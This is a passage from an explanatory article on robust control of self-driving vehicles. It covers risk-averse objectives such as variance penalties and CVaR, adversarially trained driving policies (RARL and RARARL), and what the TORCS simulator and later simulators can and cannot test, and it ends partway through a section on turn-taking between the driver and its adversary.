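# Robust control of self-driving vehicles: risk-averse and adversarially trained driving policies

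## Why a learned driving controller needs training for rare crashes

Robust control of a self-driving vehicle means designing a controller that keeps working when the vehicle, the road or the traffic differs from what its designers assumed. The difference may be small (a gust of wind, a full boot, worn tyres) or dangerous (a driver who runs a red light). Engineers can write such a controller by hand from the equations of motion, or have a computer learn one by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program drives in a simulator, receives a numerical score for what happens, and changes itself to score higher.

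A controller trained by ordinary reinforcement learning can do very well on average and still crash in rare situations. Researchers have tried two remedies. One is to change the training score so that it penalises risk as well as rewarding average performance. The other is to train the controller against an adversary, a second program rewarded for making the controller fail.

### Reinforcement learning in a car

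Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated car to keep or change lanes on an empty three-lane road. Twenty times a second, the controller receives the *state*, which is the car's position, speed and heading. It responds with an *action*, which is an acceleration between −3 and +3 metres per second squared and a steering angle of up to 20 degrees either way. The simulator then moves the car and returns a single number, the *reward*. Speed and closeness to the centre of the target lane raise the reward, while hard steering, acceleration and braking lower it. If the car leaves the road, the reward is −5 and the drive ends.

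The rule that turns states into actions is the *policy*, here a neural network. Adding up the rewards of one drive gives the *return*. Most researchers discount later rewards by a factor γ slightly below 1:

R = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99 and twenty steps a second, a crash five seconds ahead counts for about 37% of a crash right now.

Training involves running many drives and adjusting the network so that actions that led to high returns become more likely. Many algorithms do this using the *Q-value*, Q(s, a), which is the expected return if the car takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. When a car approaches a junction, for example, braking has one Q-value and holding speed has another, and the controller picks the action with the higher one. Because a Q-value is an expected return, it averages over everything that might happen next.

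### What the average hides

Suppose two trained policies each make 1,000 drives. Policy A scores +10 on 999 drives and −1,000 on the remaining one, when it crashes. Policy B is a little slower and scores +8 every time.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 8.99 | 8 |
| Variance of the return | about 1,019 | 0 |
| Mean of the worst 1% of drives | −91 | +8 |

An algorithm that maximises the mean will choose A, because a crash that subtracts a thousand points once in a thousand drives lowers the mean by only about one point.

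Raising the crash penalty to −2,000 lowers A's mean to 7.99, just below B's, but choosing a large enough penalty requires knowing how rare the crash is. If A crashed once in 10,000 drives, the penalty would have to be about −20,000 to reverse the ranking. No penalty helps when the training batch contains no crashes. A batch of 1,000 drives with policy A has a 37% chance of containing none, and A then looks like a policy that always scores +10. Ma and colleagues make both points about ordinary training: averaging can leave the expected reward high even when failures carry a large negative reward, and dangerous drives are hard to learn from because they are rare. Changing the objective addresses the averaging, while an adversary addresses the rareness by producing dangerous drives on purpose.

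A risk-averse objective is any training goal that marks a policy down for spread or for bad tails. The simplest version subtracts a *variance penalty*:

score = mean return − λ × variance of the return

The constant λ sets how heavily the designer penalizes variance. At λ = 0.001, policy A scores 8.99 − 1.02 = 7.97 and loses to B, whose variance is zero. Such a small λ is enough because variance grows with the square of the rewards, so a sensible λ for one reward scale is useless on another. Variance also counts unusually good outcomes as risk. A policy C that scores +8 on half its drives and +30 on the other half never does worse than B, yet at λ = 0.1 its score is 19 − 12.1 = 6.9, below B's 8.

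Conditional value at risk (*CVaR*) at level α avoids that oddity by averaging the return over only the worst fraction α of drives. For policy A and α = 1%, the worst ten drives out of a thousand are the crash and nine ordinary ones, so the average is (−1,000 + 90) / 10 = −91. Policies B and C both get +8. At α = 100%, CVaR is the mean, and as α shrinks it approaches the single worst outcome. The choice between A and B isn't sensitive to the exact α, since B has the higher CVaR for every α below about one half.

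To use CVaR while driving, a controller needs to estimate the whole distribution of returns for each action, because a Q-value gives only the average, which hides the tail. Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021), in *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, trained a network to output any requested quantile of the return (the 5% quantile is the value that the return falls below one time in twenty). Averaging the quantiles between 0 and α gives CVaR, and the risk-averse controller takes the action with the highest CVaR. Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, use the same approach to choose actions at junctions without traffic lights in CARLA, a driving simulator.

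### Chance and ignorance

So far, the numbers for A and B were assumed. A real controller has to estimate them from a finite number of drives, which introduces a distinction between two things that are easy to confuse because both are called "variance".

*Aleatoric uncertainty* is randomness in the world. Hoel and colleagues give the example of a junction with a blocked view, where no amount of past data can determine whether another vehicle will come out this time. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from lack of data and shrinks as data accumulates. Their example is a controller trained only on normal driving that then encounters a speeding driver or an accident.

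Researchers usually measure epistemic uncertainty with an *ensemble*, several value estimates trained on different samples of the data. The estimates differ more in situations that have few similar examples in the training data.

More data reduces the disagreement among an ensemble's estimates of policy A's mean return, but not the variation in A's return from one drive to the next. If each member estimates the mean from its own 1,000 drives, the estimate is 10.00 for a member whose sample contains no crash, 8.99 with one crash, and 7.98 with two. All three outcomes are common, so the estimates have a standard deviation of about 1. With 100,000 drives per member, that falls to about 0.1. The standard deviation of the return itself is about 32 in both cases, because A's crash rate is the same.

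A penalty on ensemble disagreement therefore penalizes lack of knowledge, steering a controller away from situations it has rarely met. This is often a good idea, since those include most of the dangerous ones. But on policy A the penalty would fade with more training while the crash rate stayed the same. A penalty on the spread of returns, or CVaR, would remain effective, provided that the estimate of the spread is right, which it may not be with little data. This is a reason to track both disagreement and spread. Hoel and colleagues compute the two variances separately and switch to a simple pre-programmed backup policy when either exceeds a threshold. Abouelazm and colleagues use a system that requests advice from an expert driving program during training when either is high, and they report success rates 5 to 7% above the same learner without advice.

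### Robust control as a game against nature

Control engineers faced the problem of imperfect models long before anyone trained a neural network to drive. They developed *robust control*, in which the designer specifies how large the disturbances and model errors may be, without assigning them probabilities, and then looks for a controller that performs acceptably under all of them. For example, a lane-keeping system might have to stay in its lane under every pattern of side wind up to some strength, regardless of how often such winds occur.

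The best-known version is *H-infinity control*. It considers an unknown disturbance w that acts on the system and an error z that should stay small, for a car perhaps the distance from the centre of the lane. The quantity to hold down is the largest factor by which any disturbance at all can grow into error. Jun Morimoto and Kenji Doya brought this idea into reinforcement learning in 2000. Morimoto and Doya, in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, write the design problem as a game over the quantity

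V = ∫ (z² − c²·w²) dt

The controller tries to make V small, while an imaginary opponent chooses the disturbance to make V large. Error raises V and disturbance lowers it, by an amount that depends on the constant c. If the controller can keep V at or below zero whatever the opponent does, the total squared error is at most c² times the total squared disturbance. A smaller c gives a tighter bound, but below some value of c no controller can guarantee it.

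This also guarantees stability when the model is wrong by up to a known amount. A model error acts like a disturbance that depends on what the system is doing, and by the small-gain theorem, the loop stays stable as long as the error amplifies signals by a factor of less than 1/c.

Morimoto and Doya trained both sides of the game by trial and error. One learner, the actor, controls the system while another, the disturber, pushes against it. In simulation, the actor learned to swing up and balance a 1-kilogram pendulum with a friction coefficient of 0.01, and was then tested on a 3-kilogram pendulum with a coefficient of 0.3. This robust controller still swung the pendulum up, whereas a controller from standard reinforcement learning failed. On the original pendulum, though, the standard controller needed fewer swings. They tested only one altered pendulum, but giving up some efficiency under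 expected conditions for robustness is typical of the approach. A driver who prepares for the worst case at every moment drives slowly, and Ma and colleagues identify excessive caution as the long-standing drawback of worst-case design in vehicles.

### Robust adversarial reinforcement learning

The pendulum has two state variables. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) scaled the idea up to deep neural networks, and most adversarial training in this field derives from its method, RARL. Pinto and colleagues wanted to address the *reality gap*, the differences between a simulator and the real machine that make a policy behave differently in the two.

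RARL has two players. The protagonist is the policy meant for use. The adversary applies forces to chosen points on the simulated body, and its reward at each step is the protagonist's reward with the sign reversed. Whatever one gains the other loses, which makes this a *zero-sum game*. If μ stands for the protagonist's policy and ν for the adversary's, the objective is

max over μ of min over ν of E[ r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + … ]

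The goal is to find the protagonist whose expected return is highest when it faces the adversary that is worst for it. Neural networks make this problem too hard to solve exactly, so Pinto and colleagues train the two in alternation. They freeze the adversary and improve the protagonist on simulated episodes for several rounds, then freeze the protagonist and improve the adversary on fresh episodes, and repeat. The adversary has to keep learning because a protagonist that always faced the same one could memorise its behaviour.

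Pinto and colleagues argue that practice against shoves helps a controller cope with an inaccurate simulator because modelling errors can be treated as extra forces. If the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, the effect is the same as a force at the point of contact that opposes the motion.

The claim is sound mechanics, as an error in a car's mass shows. Suppose the simulator assumes a car of 1,500 kilograms and the real one, with passengers and luggage, weighs 1,800. An engine force that accelerates the simulated car at 3 metres per second squared accelerates the real car at only 2.5, as if someone were pulling the simulated car backwards with 750 newtons. Under braking, this apparent force points forwards. Because the force depends on the driver's actions, random noise would imitate it badly. Morimoto and Doya had warned that disturbances from modelling errors tend to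 be correlated in this way. A learned adversary can produce such patterns because it takes the state as input.

The limit on the adversary's force is also hard to set. If ice cuts the available braking from 8 metres per second squared to 1, the equivalent push on the 1,500-kilogram car is 10,500 newtons. A limit of 1,000 newtons is enough to represent the luggage but far too small to represent the ice. If the limit is raised to 10,500 newtons, the adversary could use up nearly all of a car's grip on a dry road, and the protagonist may learn little from that except to go slowly.

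Pinto and colleagues present the limit on the adversary's force as a stand-in for the α of CVaR. A stronger adversary pushes training towards worse percentiles of the return, and with a zero-strength adversary, training is ordinary reinforcement learning. They offer no formula for converting newtons into percentiles, so the comparison is only intuitive. For at least one risk-averse objective, the link to adversarial training is exact. *Provably Efficient Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive and Robust Adversarial RL* relies on a proof that maximising an exponential utility, which penalises low returns increasingly steeply, is equivalent to a zero-sum game against a hypothetical adversary. CVaR is also equivalent to a worst-case reweighting of the drives.

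Each player in RARL still maximises an *expected* return, so the protagonist can make the same trade-off as policy A even when it trains against an adversary. *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Seita and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Berkeley method RARARL to address this problem.

#### What the 2017 experiments found

The experiments used no cars and no physical robots. Pinto and colleagues trained simple jointed bodies in the physics simulator MuJoCo, with small networks of two 64-neuron layers, and compared RARL with the same training algorithm without an adversary. They trained 50 policies per task from different random starts. The version of *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* that appeared at the ICML conference adds a four-legged "ant" to the original five tasks. The best policy of each kind, tested without any disturbance, earned these returns:

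| Simulated body | Without adversary | RARL |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,093 | 5,444 |
| Walker2D | 5,418 | 5,854 |
| Ant | 5,299 | 5,482 |
| Swimmer | 358 | 354 |
| Hopper | 3,614 | 3,590 |

RARL beats the baseline by 3 to 8% on three bodies and trails it by about 1% on two. These results only partly support the claim in the paper's summary that RARL beats the baseline even with no adversary present. The average over all 50 training runs fits that claim better, since RARL came out ahead on each of the four bodies for which Pinto and colleagues plot the curves. Training with an adversary seems to have made good results more consistent from run to run without always improving the best result.

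Pinto and colleagues tested the trained policies with different body masses and ground friction, which is more relevant to the reality gap. Over most combinations, the RARL policies lost less of their return than the baseline. They also did better when a new adversary attacked the finished policies, although they had trained under similar attacks. Changing the mass in the same simulator is a much milder shift than moving from any simulator to a real vehicle.

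#### What later work made of it

The alternating scheme can fail even on a very simple system. In 2020, Zhang, Hu and Başar, in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to a single number that grows by a factor of 2.7 at each step without control. Their starting controller cut the factor to 0.63, so that deviations died away, but training the adversary against it made the system unstable. With a more robust starting controller, the system remained stable while the adversary trained fully, but became unstable when the protagonist trained next. Both failures occurred with exact gradients, so noisy data did not cause them. Zhang and colleagues fixed the problem by training the adversary to completion after each small step of the protagonist. They proved that this method converges in linear systems if the first controller can already withstand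 the worst disturbance.

Nobody has a comparable proof for a neural network that drives. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) describes the game's equilibrium as typically hard to find with deep networks, and raises the difficulty gradually instead of starting at full strength. Overpowering adversaries also remain a problem. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) still call RARL a dominant paradigm, but they show a simulated walker that spends much of its training collapsed or barely moving, and so learns little about walking, because the adversary keeps knocking it over. They address this by reducing the adversary's reward whenever the walker is close to falling.

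### Where an adversary can act

Pinto and colleagues let the adversary push on the body. Other researchers have let it attack elsewhere, and on a vehicle it can attack in four places.

The adversary can interfere with the vehicle's own actions, for example by changing the steering angle that the policy commands. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) describes two established ways to do this: the adversary's command replaces the policy's with a fixed probability, or the car always executes a blend of both. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) lists a harsher variant in which the adversary periodically takes control.

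An attack on the *dynamics* changes the effect of the controller's commands without changing the commands themselves, for example through outside forces, a different mass or a slippery surface. Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) uses this kind of attack.

Attacks on *observations* corrupt the policy's input without changing the car or the road. The car still carries out commands correctly, but the policy bases those commands on false information. According to *Falsification-Based Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2020), some researchers alter only the camera image, while others alter the entire list of state values.

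The choice of disturbance matters. *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* (2022) compared ordinary and robust policies on continuous control tasks with disturbed actions, dynamics and observations. Every policy had some inherent resistance to disturbed actions, but disturbed dynamics and observations did more harm. The robust methods were not consistently much better than the ordinary ones. Whether these results hold for cars is an open question, but if they do, an adversary that tampers with the steering command trains the driving policy against the kind of disturbance it already resists best.

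Last, the adversary can drive the *other road users*. General surveys of the field do not treat this as a separate category. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025), for example, sorts robust methods by whether they target observations, dynamics, actions or rewards. Surrounding traffic is formally part of the dynamics, since it helps determine the next state, but in practice it deserves separate treatment for two reasons. First, the ego vehicle, meaning the one that the tested policy controls, works properly, and the danger comes from someone else's driving, as it does in many real crashes. Second, the adversary needs a different kind of limit. An engineer can cap a force by setting a number, but a hostile car has to drive as a human might and leave the ego vehicle a way to avoid the crash. Researchers call a dangerous situation *solvable* if at least one available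 response avoids the crash.

The adversary can create unsolvable situations in all four places. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) points out that earlier adversarial methods assumed the range of permitted disturbances had already been set correctly. If the range is too narrow, the driving policy never encounters the crashes it needs to practise for, while too wide a range makes it train for crashes that no driver could avoid.

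## TORCS and what a driving simulator can test

An adversary has to make the protagonist crash repeatedly, so researchers train the two in simulators. Pan and colleagues tested RARARL, the Berkeley method, in TORCS (The Open Racing Car Simulator) because its crashes can represent the catastrophes that a risk-averse policy should avoid. TORCS is a free, open-source racing game. Eric Espié and Christophe Guionneau started it, and Bernhard Wymann and other contributors now develop it. It dates from 1997, according to TORCS's *FAQ* (2026).

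### What the physics computes

TORCS calculates the motion of each car in steps of 0.002 seconds. It works out the forces on the car, treats the resulting acceleration as constant for the length of the step, and updates speed and position (Euler's method):

new speed = old speed + acceleration × 0.002 s

Wymann, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2015), in *TORCS*, list the factors the simulator uses to calculate the forces on a car. The car body, engine and wheels all have mass and rotational inertia. Cars differ in their suspension and in their differential, the gearing that lets the left and right wheels turn at different speeds. Tyre grip depends on the type of ground and on whether the tyre is sliding. Air resistance slows the car, though less so in another car's slipstream, and ground effect presses the car onto the road. Wymann (2017), in *News*, later announced a model of tyre wear and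 temperature. Damage is modelled much more crudely, as points that put a car out of the race when it collects too many.

TORCS models mass and grip, which an adversary acting on the dynamics would change, so it suits that kind of test. Its physics engine is simple, though, and a policy trained in it may come to rely on the simplifications. Researchers who need better physics can plug in their own module.

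TORCS calls the driving program for a command every 0.02 seconds, or once every ten physics steps. At 200 kilometres per hour, the car covers 1.1 metres between commands.

### Connecting a learning program

In the original design of TORCS, a driver is C or C++ code compiled into the simulator. *Simulated Car Racing Championship* (Loiacono, Cardamone and Lanzi, 2013) explains that this makes fair comparison hard, because each driver can read anything in the simulator's memory, including the shape of the whole track. A driver whose code runs slowly also delays all the others. The paper's competition software moves the driver into a separate program, which can be written in any language and exchanges network messages with TORCS. If no command arrives within 10 milliseconds of real time, the car repeats its last one.

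Through this link, the driver receives a fixed list of readings:

- 19 distances to the edge of the track, in directions the driver can choose, up to 200 metres
- 36 distances to the nearest opponent, each covering 10 degrees around the car
- the car's speed, its angle to the track, its distance from the centre line, its engine and wheel speeds, its fuel and its damage

The driving program sends back throttle and brake (each from 0 to 1), steering (from −1 to +1, or up to 21 degrees either way), clutch and gear.

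The distances are exact unless the researcher switches on noise, which has a standard deviation of 20 metres on each track reading and 4 metres on each opponent reading. Each error is independent of the one before, so a driver that averages 25 track readings, half a second's worth, cuts the standard deviation from 20 metres to 4, though the average is slightly out of date. Averaging doesn't remove the error caused by low sun in a real camera, because the glare lasts for many seconds.

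A policy can also drive from the rendered picture, which is harder because it then has to infer its own speed and position.

Most reinforcement learning researchers add a Python wrapper to TORCS. ucbdrive's *Python interface for The Open Racing Car Simulator (TORCS)*, from Berkeley, reduces the simulator to two calls. One starts a new drive, and the other takes an action and returns the next observation, the reward and a flag for whether the drive has ended. Any standard learning algorithm can use these calls, so it is easy to run several on the same task.

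### Why it became a common test bench

By 2015, Wymann and colleagues had counted more than 300 research papers that used TORCS. The simulator is free and runs on almost any computer; the stated minimum is a 400-megahertz processor. With the graphics off, it runs at 20 times real time or more, according to Loiacono and colleagues.

A faster simulator makes rare crashes easier to observe. Policy A from the previous section crashes once in 1,000 drives. If each drive lasts two minutes, that is one crash in about 33 hours of driving on average. At 20 times real time, the simulator covers those hours in an hour and 40 minutes, and several copies can run at once.

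Policies that learn from images lose part of this advantage because TORCS has to draw every frame. In the normal display mode, they will probably also see different frames in two runs of the same race, because the simulator draws a frame whenever it has caught up with the clock, and the timing depends on what else the computer is doing. TORCS's *Architecture Overview* recommends a separate capture mode that draws frames at exact moments of simulated time.

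TORCS also appealed to researchers because it allows continuous control. A TORCS car can take any steering angle within its range, whereas many early successes of deep reinforcement learning came in video games with a handful of buttons. *End-to-End Deep Reinforcement Learning for Lane Keeping Assist* (2016) compared a learner limited to a few fixed steering actions with one that could steer continuously, on the same track. They did about equally well on the straight, but only the continuous one drove the bends smoothly.

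Wang, Jia and Weng (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, say they chose TORCS to avoid physical damage. Researchers can also turn off simulated damage, which Loiacono and colleagues recommend for long experiments because damage changes how a car drives. A policy trained that way can scrape along a barrier and lose only speed, unless the reward penalises contact. Crash counts from two TORCS studies are therefore hard to compare without knowing both the damage settings and the reward.

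### Races and a lane-keeping study

Researchers competed in the Simulated Car Racing Championship, a series held at conferences on evolutionary computation and game AI. Entries raced on tracks their makers hadn't seen, first alone against the clock and then against each other. In *Ahura*, Bonyadi, Michalewicz and colleagues built a winning driver from five hand-designed modules rather than a neural network. One module was for getting unstuck, and an evolutionary algorithm tuned the driver's 23 parameters. Hobbyists had a separate endurance championship, which ran for about six months a year.

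*Learning predictive representations in autonomous driving to improve deep reinforcement learning* (Graves, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2020) used TORCS for lane keeping. One network takes two successive camera frames, the speed and the last action as input. It predicts how far off-centre the car would be, and at what angle to the road, if the car kept repeating roughly that action for various lengths of time, up to about three seconds. A prediction that the car would drift off the road indicates a bend ahead. A second network uses the predictions to choose the steering and speed.

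They removed all opponents and all sloping roads. A drive ended when the car left its lane or after 1,200 steps, which is 120 seconds. The paper prints the reward per step as

r = 0.0002 · v · (cos β + |α|)

where v is the speed in kilometres per hour, β the angle between car and road, and α the distance from the lane centre. The plus sign is almost certainly a misprint, since it would pay the car for driving off-centre. Results from a small robot in the same paper support this reading. The robot's reward had the same form without the factor 0.0002. In one test it averaged 0.32 metres per second, 0.13 of a half-lane off-centre and 0.13 radians off-angle, and it collected 2.68 points per second. At ten steps a second, the formula with a minus sign gives about 2.75, and with a plus sign about 3.6.

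This reward has no penalty for crashing. A car that drives perfectly at 100 kilometres per hour earns 24 points in two minutes, and one that leaves the lane after a minute keeps the 12 points it has earned. Drifting over the line reduces the total as much as hitting a wall at full speed. This reward is reasonable for a study of steering, but it is poorly suited to testing a risk-averse objective, because no drive scores far below zero.

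Graves and colleagues trained policies on 34 tracks and tested them on six others. On three of the six, no learned policy completed the track because the images looked too different from those of the training roads. On the other three, the policy with several prediction spans came close to a hand-designed controller and matched its smoothness.

The robot also did well, driving between strips of tape on a carpet at up to 0.4 metres per second. But it had learned from 40 hours of its own real-world recordings, so its success isn't evidence that a policy trained in TORCS works outside the simulator.

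### What a racing track leaves out

A TORCS track has no pedestrians, cyclists, junctions or traffic lights. There is no speed limit and nobody has right of way, so a policy can't break traffic law or learn to obey it. The range readings report the distance to the track edge directly, whereas a real car has to work that out from camera or lidar data, and much can go wrong on the way. (Lidar measures distances with laser pulses.)

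The other drivers are unrealistic too. TORCS comes with around 100 opponents, some of which can beat human players, but they are programmed to race, so they don't hesitate, let others go first or get distracted. Many studies don't use them. *Control Regularization for Reduced Variance Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reported that, to its authors' knowledge, deep reinforcement learning had raced only in TORCS's practice mode, in which the car is alone on the track.

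*MADRaS* (Santara, Rudra and colleagues, 2020) tries to narrow the gap with an extension that adds traffic. Its sample cars hold a steady speed, speed up and slow down in waves, change lanes at random, stop at random or park. The extension also picks a new track for each drive, because a policy trained on a single track often memorises it. But a car that changes lanes at random isn't responding to other drivers. A human driver will usually brake or sound the horn when a vehicle drifts towards them, and training among scripted cars doesn't teach a policy to expect these reactions.

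### Which safety claims a TORCS result supports

TORCS is good for comparing training methods. If one policy leaves the track less often than another with the same car, tracks and disturbances, its training made it better at controlling a vehicle near the limits of grip. Tests in TORCS can also show whether a policy tolerates a heavier car or a slippery surface, to the extent that the simulated tyres behave like real ones.

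A comparison of driving policies in TORCS can be useful for real roads even if the crash rates differ, as long as the policies rank in the same order. But the ranking can also reverse. A policy that has learned to brake at the last moment because simulated tyres always grip may beat a cautious one in TORCS and do worse in real rain.

A TORCS result can't show how often a driving policy would crash per kilometre on public roads, or whether it would notice a child between parked cars or give way. TORCS has no pedestrians, so a record of no pedestrian collisions is not evidence that a policy avoids them. A later section discusses what simulated crashes can prove in law or statistics.

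Failures in a simulator are often more informative than successes. A policy that fails on an unfamiliar-looking racetrack, as happened in the 2020 study, isn't ready to drive in a city.

### The simulators in later work

Later studies used simulators that are simpler than TORCS in some ways and richer in others. In a *two-dimensional vehicle model*, the car is a shape on a flat plane. The usual version, the bicycle model, merges the two wheels on each axle into one and omits the suspension. *SUMO* simulates traffic across whole road networks but models each car in little detail. *MetaDrive* generates varied roads or rebuilds them from recordings, and uses simple graphics so that a policy can train quickly. *CARLA* renders a detailed city with pedestrians and weather, and simulates cameras and lidar.

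A simulator with more realistic graphics isn't necessarily a better test of control. Santara and colleagues criticized CARLA in 2020 for varying mostly how the scene looks, and less how the car and the traffic behave.

A *learned world model* replaces much of the hand-written simulator with a neural network that generates the next moment of a scene. In February, the robotaxi company Waymo (2026) announced one built on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind. Waymo's model produces both camera and lidar images. In one demonstration, Waymo's driving software evades a car coming the wrong way. The scene starts as a recording of a real event and continues with generated images.

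Waymo engineers can build simulated scenes from text prompts, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026). Clubic, a French technology site, gives the examples of a flooded street, an elephant crossing an avenue and a pedestrian in a dinosaur costume. It reports that engineers can also move other road users and change the lights or lane widths. A Waymo spokeswoman told TTNews that traditional simulators are limited by the driving data that companies collect, while the new one covers situations the fleet has never encountered.

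Generated scenes directly address the shortage of rare events, but they can't be checked for accuracy because there are no recordings to compare them with. If the generated elephant moves wrongly, or the water is too easy to drive through, the policy will train on the error.

| Simulator | Vehicle physics | Sensors | Traffic | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORCS | Tyres, suspension, aerodynamics, simple damage | Exact distances with optional noise, or game graphics | Racing opponents, or scripted cars with an extension | 20 times real time or more without graphics |
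| Two-dimensional models | A few equations on a flat plane | None: the policy receives positions and speeds | Whatever the researcher programs | Very fast |
| SUMO | Minimal | None | Large numbers of rule-following vehicles, junctions, traffic lights | Faster than real time for large networks |
| MetaDrive | General-purpose physics engine | Simple lidar and camera images | Rule-following cars or replayed recordings | Faster than real time on an ordinary computer |
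| CARLA | Game-engine car with tyres and suspension | Rendered cameras, lidar and radar | Rule-following cars, pedestrians, junctions, traffic lights | Slow with several sensors, needs a strong graphics card |
| Waymo's World Model | Scene motion learned from video | Generated camera and lidar images | Road users that engineers can place and move | A real-time version exists |

### What researchers use in 2026

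TORCS is still in development and now offers version 1.3.10 with 73 experimental tracks. Research on complete driving systems has mostly moved to other simulators. Reinforcement learning studies often use CARLA, as Abouelazm and colleagues did for their junction experiments. Developers of camera-based policies increasingly test on several benchmarks.

KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) presents a policy that drives from a front camera and uses the same network weights on six benchmarks, including AlpaSim, an NVIDIA simulator that reconstructs scenes from recorded drives. The policy learned by imitating about 1,800 hours of human driving from publicly available data, and it outscored NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1, which used 80,000 hours of proprietary data. The developers left out lidar because some of the benchmarks don't provide it.

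A characteristic failure of imitation is learning to predict that a car's next speed will be its current speed, which is the best guess in most recorded driving. A policy that does this predicts recordings well but brakes too late when the car ahead slows down. A *closed-loop* test, in which the vehicle's actions change what happens next, reveals the failure because the late braking causes a collision. TORCS has no pedestrians, but it has always been closed-loop.

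KE:SAI also points out that earlier fully open driving models either used a single benchmark or needed separately tuned weights for each benchmark. A good score on one benchmark may therefore depend heavily on tuning for it. The same doubt applies to the Berkeley experiment, which Pan and colleagues ran on a single TORCS track, the Michigan Speedway.

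## The Berkeley experiment: a risk-averse driver against a crash-seeking adversary

Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) rewards its adversary for lowering the protagonist's total score. On a racetrack, an adversary can do that by nudging the car off the centre line lap after lap, without causing a crash. Pan and colleagues argue that a protagonist trained this way meets too few catastrophes to learn to guard against them. In their method, RARARL, the protagonist avoids actions whose value is uncertain, and the adversary seeks them out. They presented it in 2019 at ICRA, a robotics conference.

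### A network with ten heads

Both players learn with DQN (deep Q-network), an algorithm that trains a neural network to estimate the Q-value of every available action. The car usually takes the action with the highest estimate. The network's input is four consecutive colour images of 84 by 84 pixels, because a single image can't show speed. Three convolutional layers pick out visual patterns, and a dense layer combines these into 512 numbers. Ten small output layers, called *heads*, each use these numbers to produce their own Q-values for the car's nine possible actions.

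Osband, Blundell and colleagues introduced this design in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (2016) to make a learner explore well. Their program picks one head at random for each drive and uses it to choose every action. If that head overrates an untried route, the program follows the route to the end and the network learns where it leads. Picking a new head at every step didn't work in their test, because the learner didn't follow any one plan for long enough. Pan and colleagues also use one head per training drive, but they treat the spread of the ten estimates as a measure of risk.

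Sharing most of the network among the heads reduces computing time but makes the heads more alike, as Osband and colleagues acknowledge. In the Berkeley network, each head has about 4,600 weights of its own (512 × 9), compared with 1.6 million in the shared dense layer. If the shared layers don't detect a wall, none of the ten heads can account for it, and their agreement looks like confidence.

### Penalising disagreement

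Before choosing, the protagonist lowers the value of each action according to how much the heads disagree about it, and the adversary raises it:

protagonist: adjusted Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) − λ × variance of the ten heads' Q(s, a)

adversary: adjusted Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + λ × variance of the ten heads' Q(s, a)

Pan and colleagues set λ to 0.1 for both players. In a 2018 extended abstract, they had given the adversary a λ of 1, ten times the protagonist's. Neither version compares different settings of λ.

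A made-up example with five heads instead of ten shows what the penalty does:

| Action | Estimates of the five heads | Mean | Variance | Mean − 0.1 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the lane | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.004 | 2.00 |
| Risky move | 4, 4, 4, 4, −4 | 2.4 | 10.24 | 1.38 |

If the car considers only the mean, it makes the risky move. With the penalty, it keeps its lane for any λ above about 0.04. The heads might disagree like this if each had trained on a different sample of past drives and only the fifth head's sample contained a crash, in which case the disagreement would reflect a rare event that barely affects the mean.

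Suppose the adversary's five heads hold exactly the opposite values. Lane-keeping then has a mean of −2.0 and the risky move −2.4, so without the bonus the adversary would keep the lane, which gives the protagonist a lower reward on average. With the bonus, the risky move rises to −1.38 and the adversary chooses it. It accepts less average damage in exchange for a chance of a crash, as Pan and colleagues intended.

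They also state that equal λs make this a zero-sum game. That's true in the example, because the two sets of heads mirror each other and the adjusted values cancel. But the two players have separate networks that learn from separate memories, and the adversary collects only about a tenth as much experience. If its heads all agreed on −2.4 for the risky move, its adjusted value would stay at −2.4 while the protagonist's was 1.38. The rewards would still sum to zero, but the adjusted values, which the players act on, would not. This has little bearing on the measured scores, but it means that mathematical results about zero-sum games don't automatically apply to RARARL.

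### Taking turns at the wheel

The protagonist drives alone for the first 550,000 steps. Its actions are all random until step 10,000, and the random share then falls to 2% by step 500,000. The last 50,000 steps give its driving policy time to settle. Pan and colleagues delay the adversary because a protagonist that faced it from the beginning couldn't collect any reward.

From then on, the adversary takes one step for every ten by the protagonist. During its step, it has full control of the car and chooses from the same nine actions. This attack on the vehicle's actions is harsh because it replaces the protagonist's command entirely. RARL's adversary, by contrast, applies its forces while the protagonist acts.

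The adversary controls only one step in eleven, but it can still cause a crash because small pushes in the same direction add up. Suppose each of 100 interventions moves the car one unit left, one unit right or not at all. Random choices would typically leave the car about 8 units from where it would have been, while pushing right every time would leave it 100 units away. Neither figure is realistic, because the protagonist corrects the car's course between pushes, but the difference explains two drives that Pan and colleagues illustrate. Their trained adversary forces an ordinary DQN driver to the right and into a wall, while random interventions barely change its path.

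Turn-taking also changes what each player learns. Ordinary DQN adjusts a Q-value towards the reward of the current step plus the discounted value of the next state. When the protagonist is about to hand over control, the target becomes

r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·(highest Q-value in the state after that)

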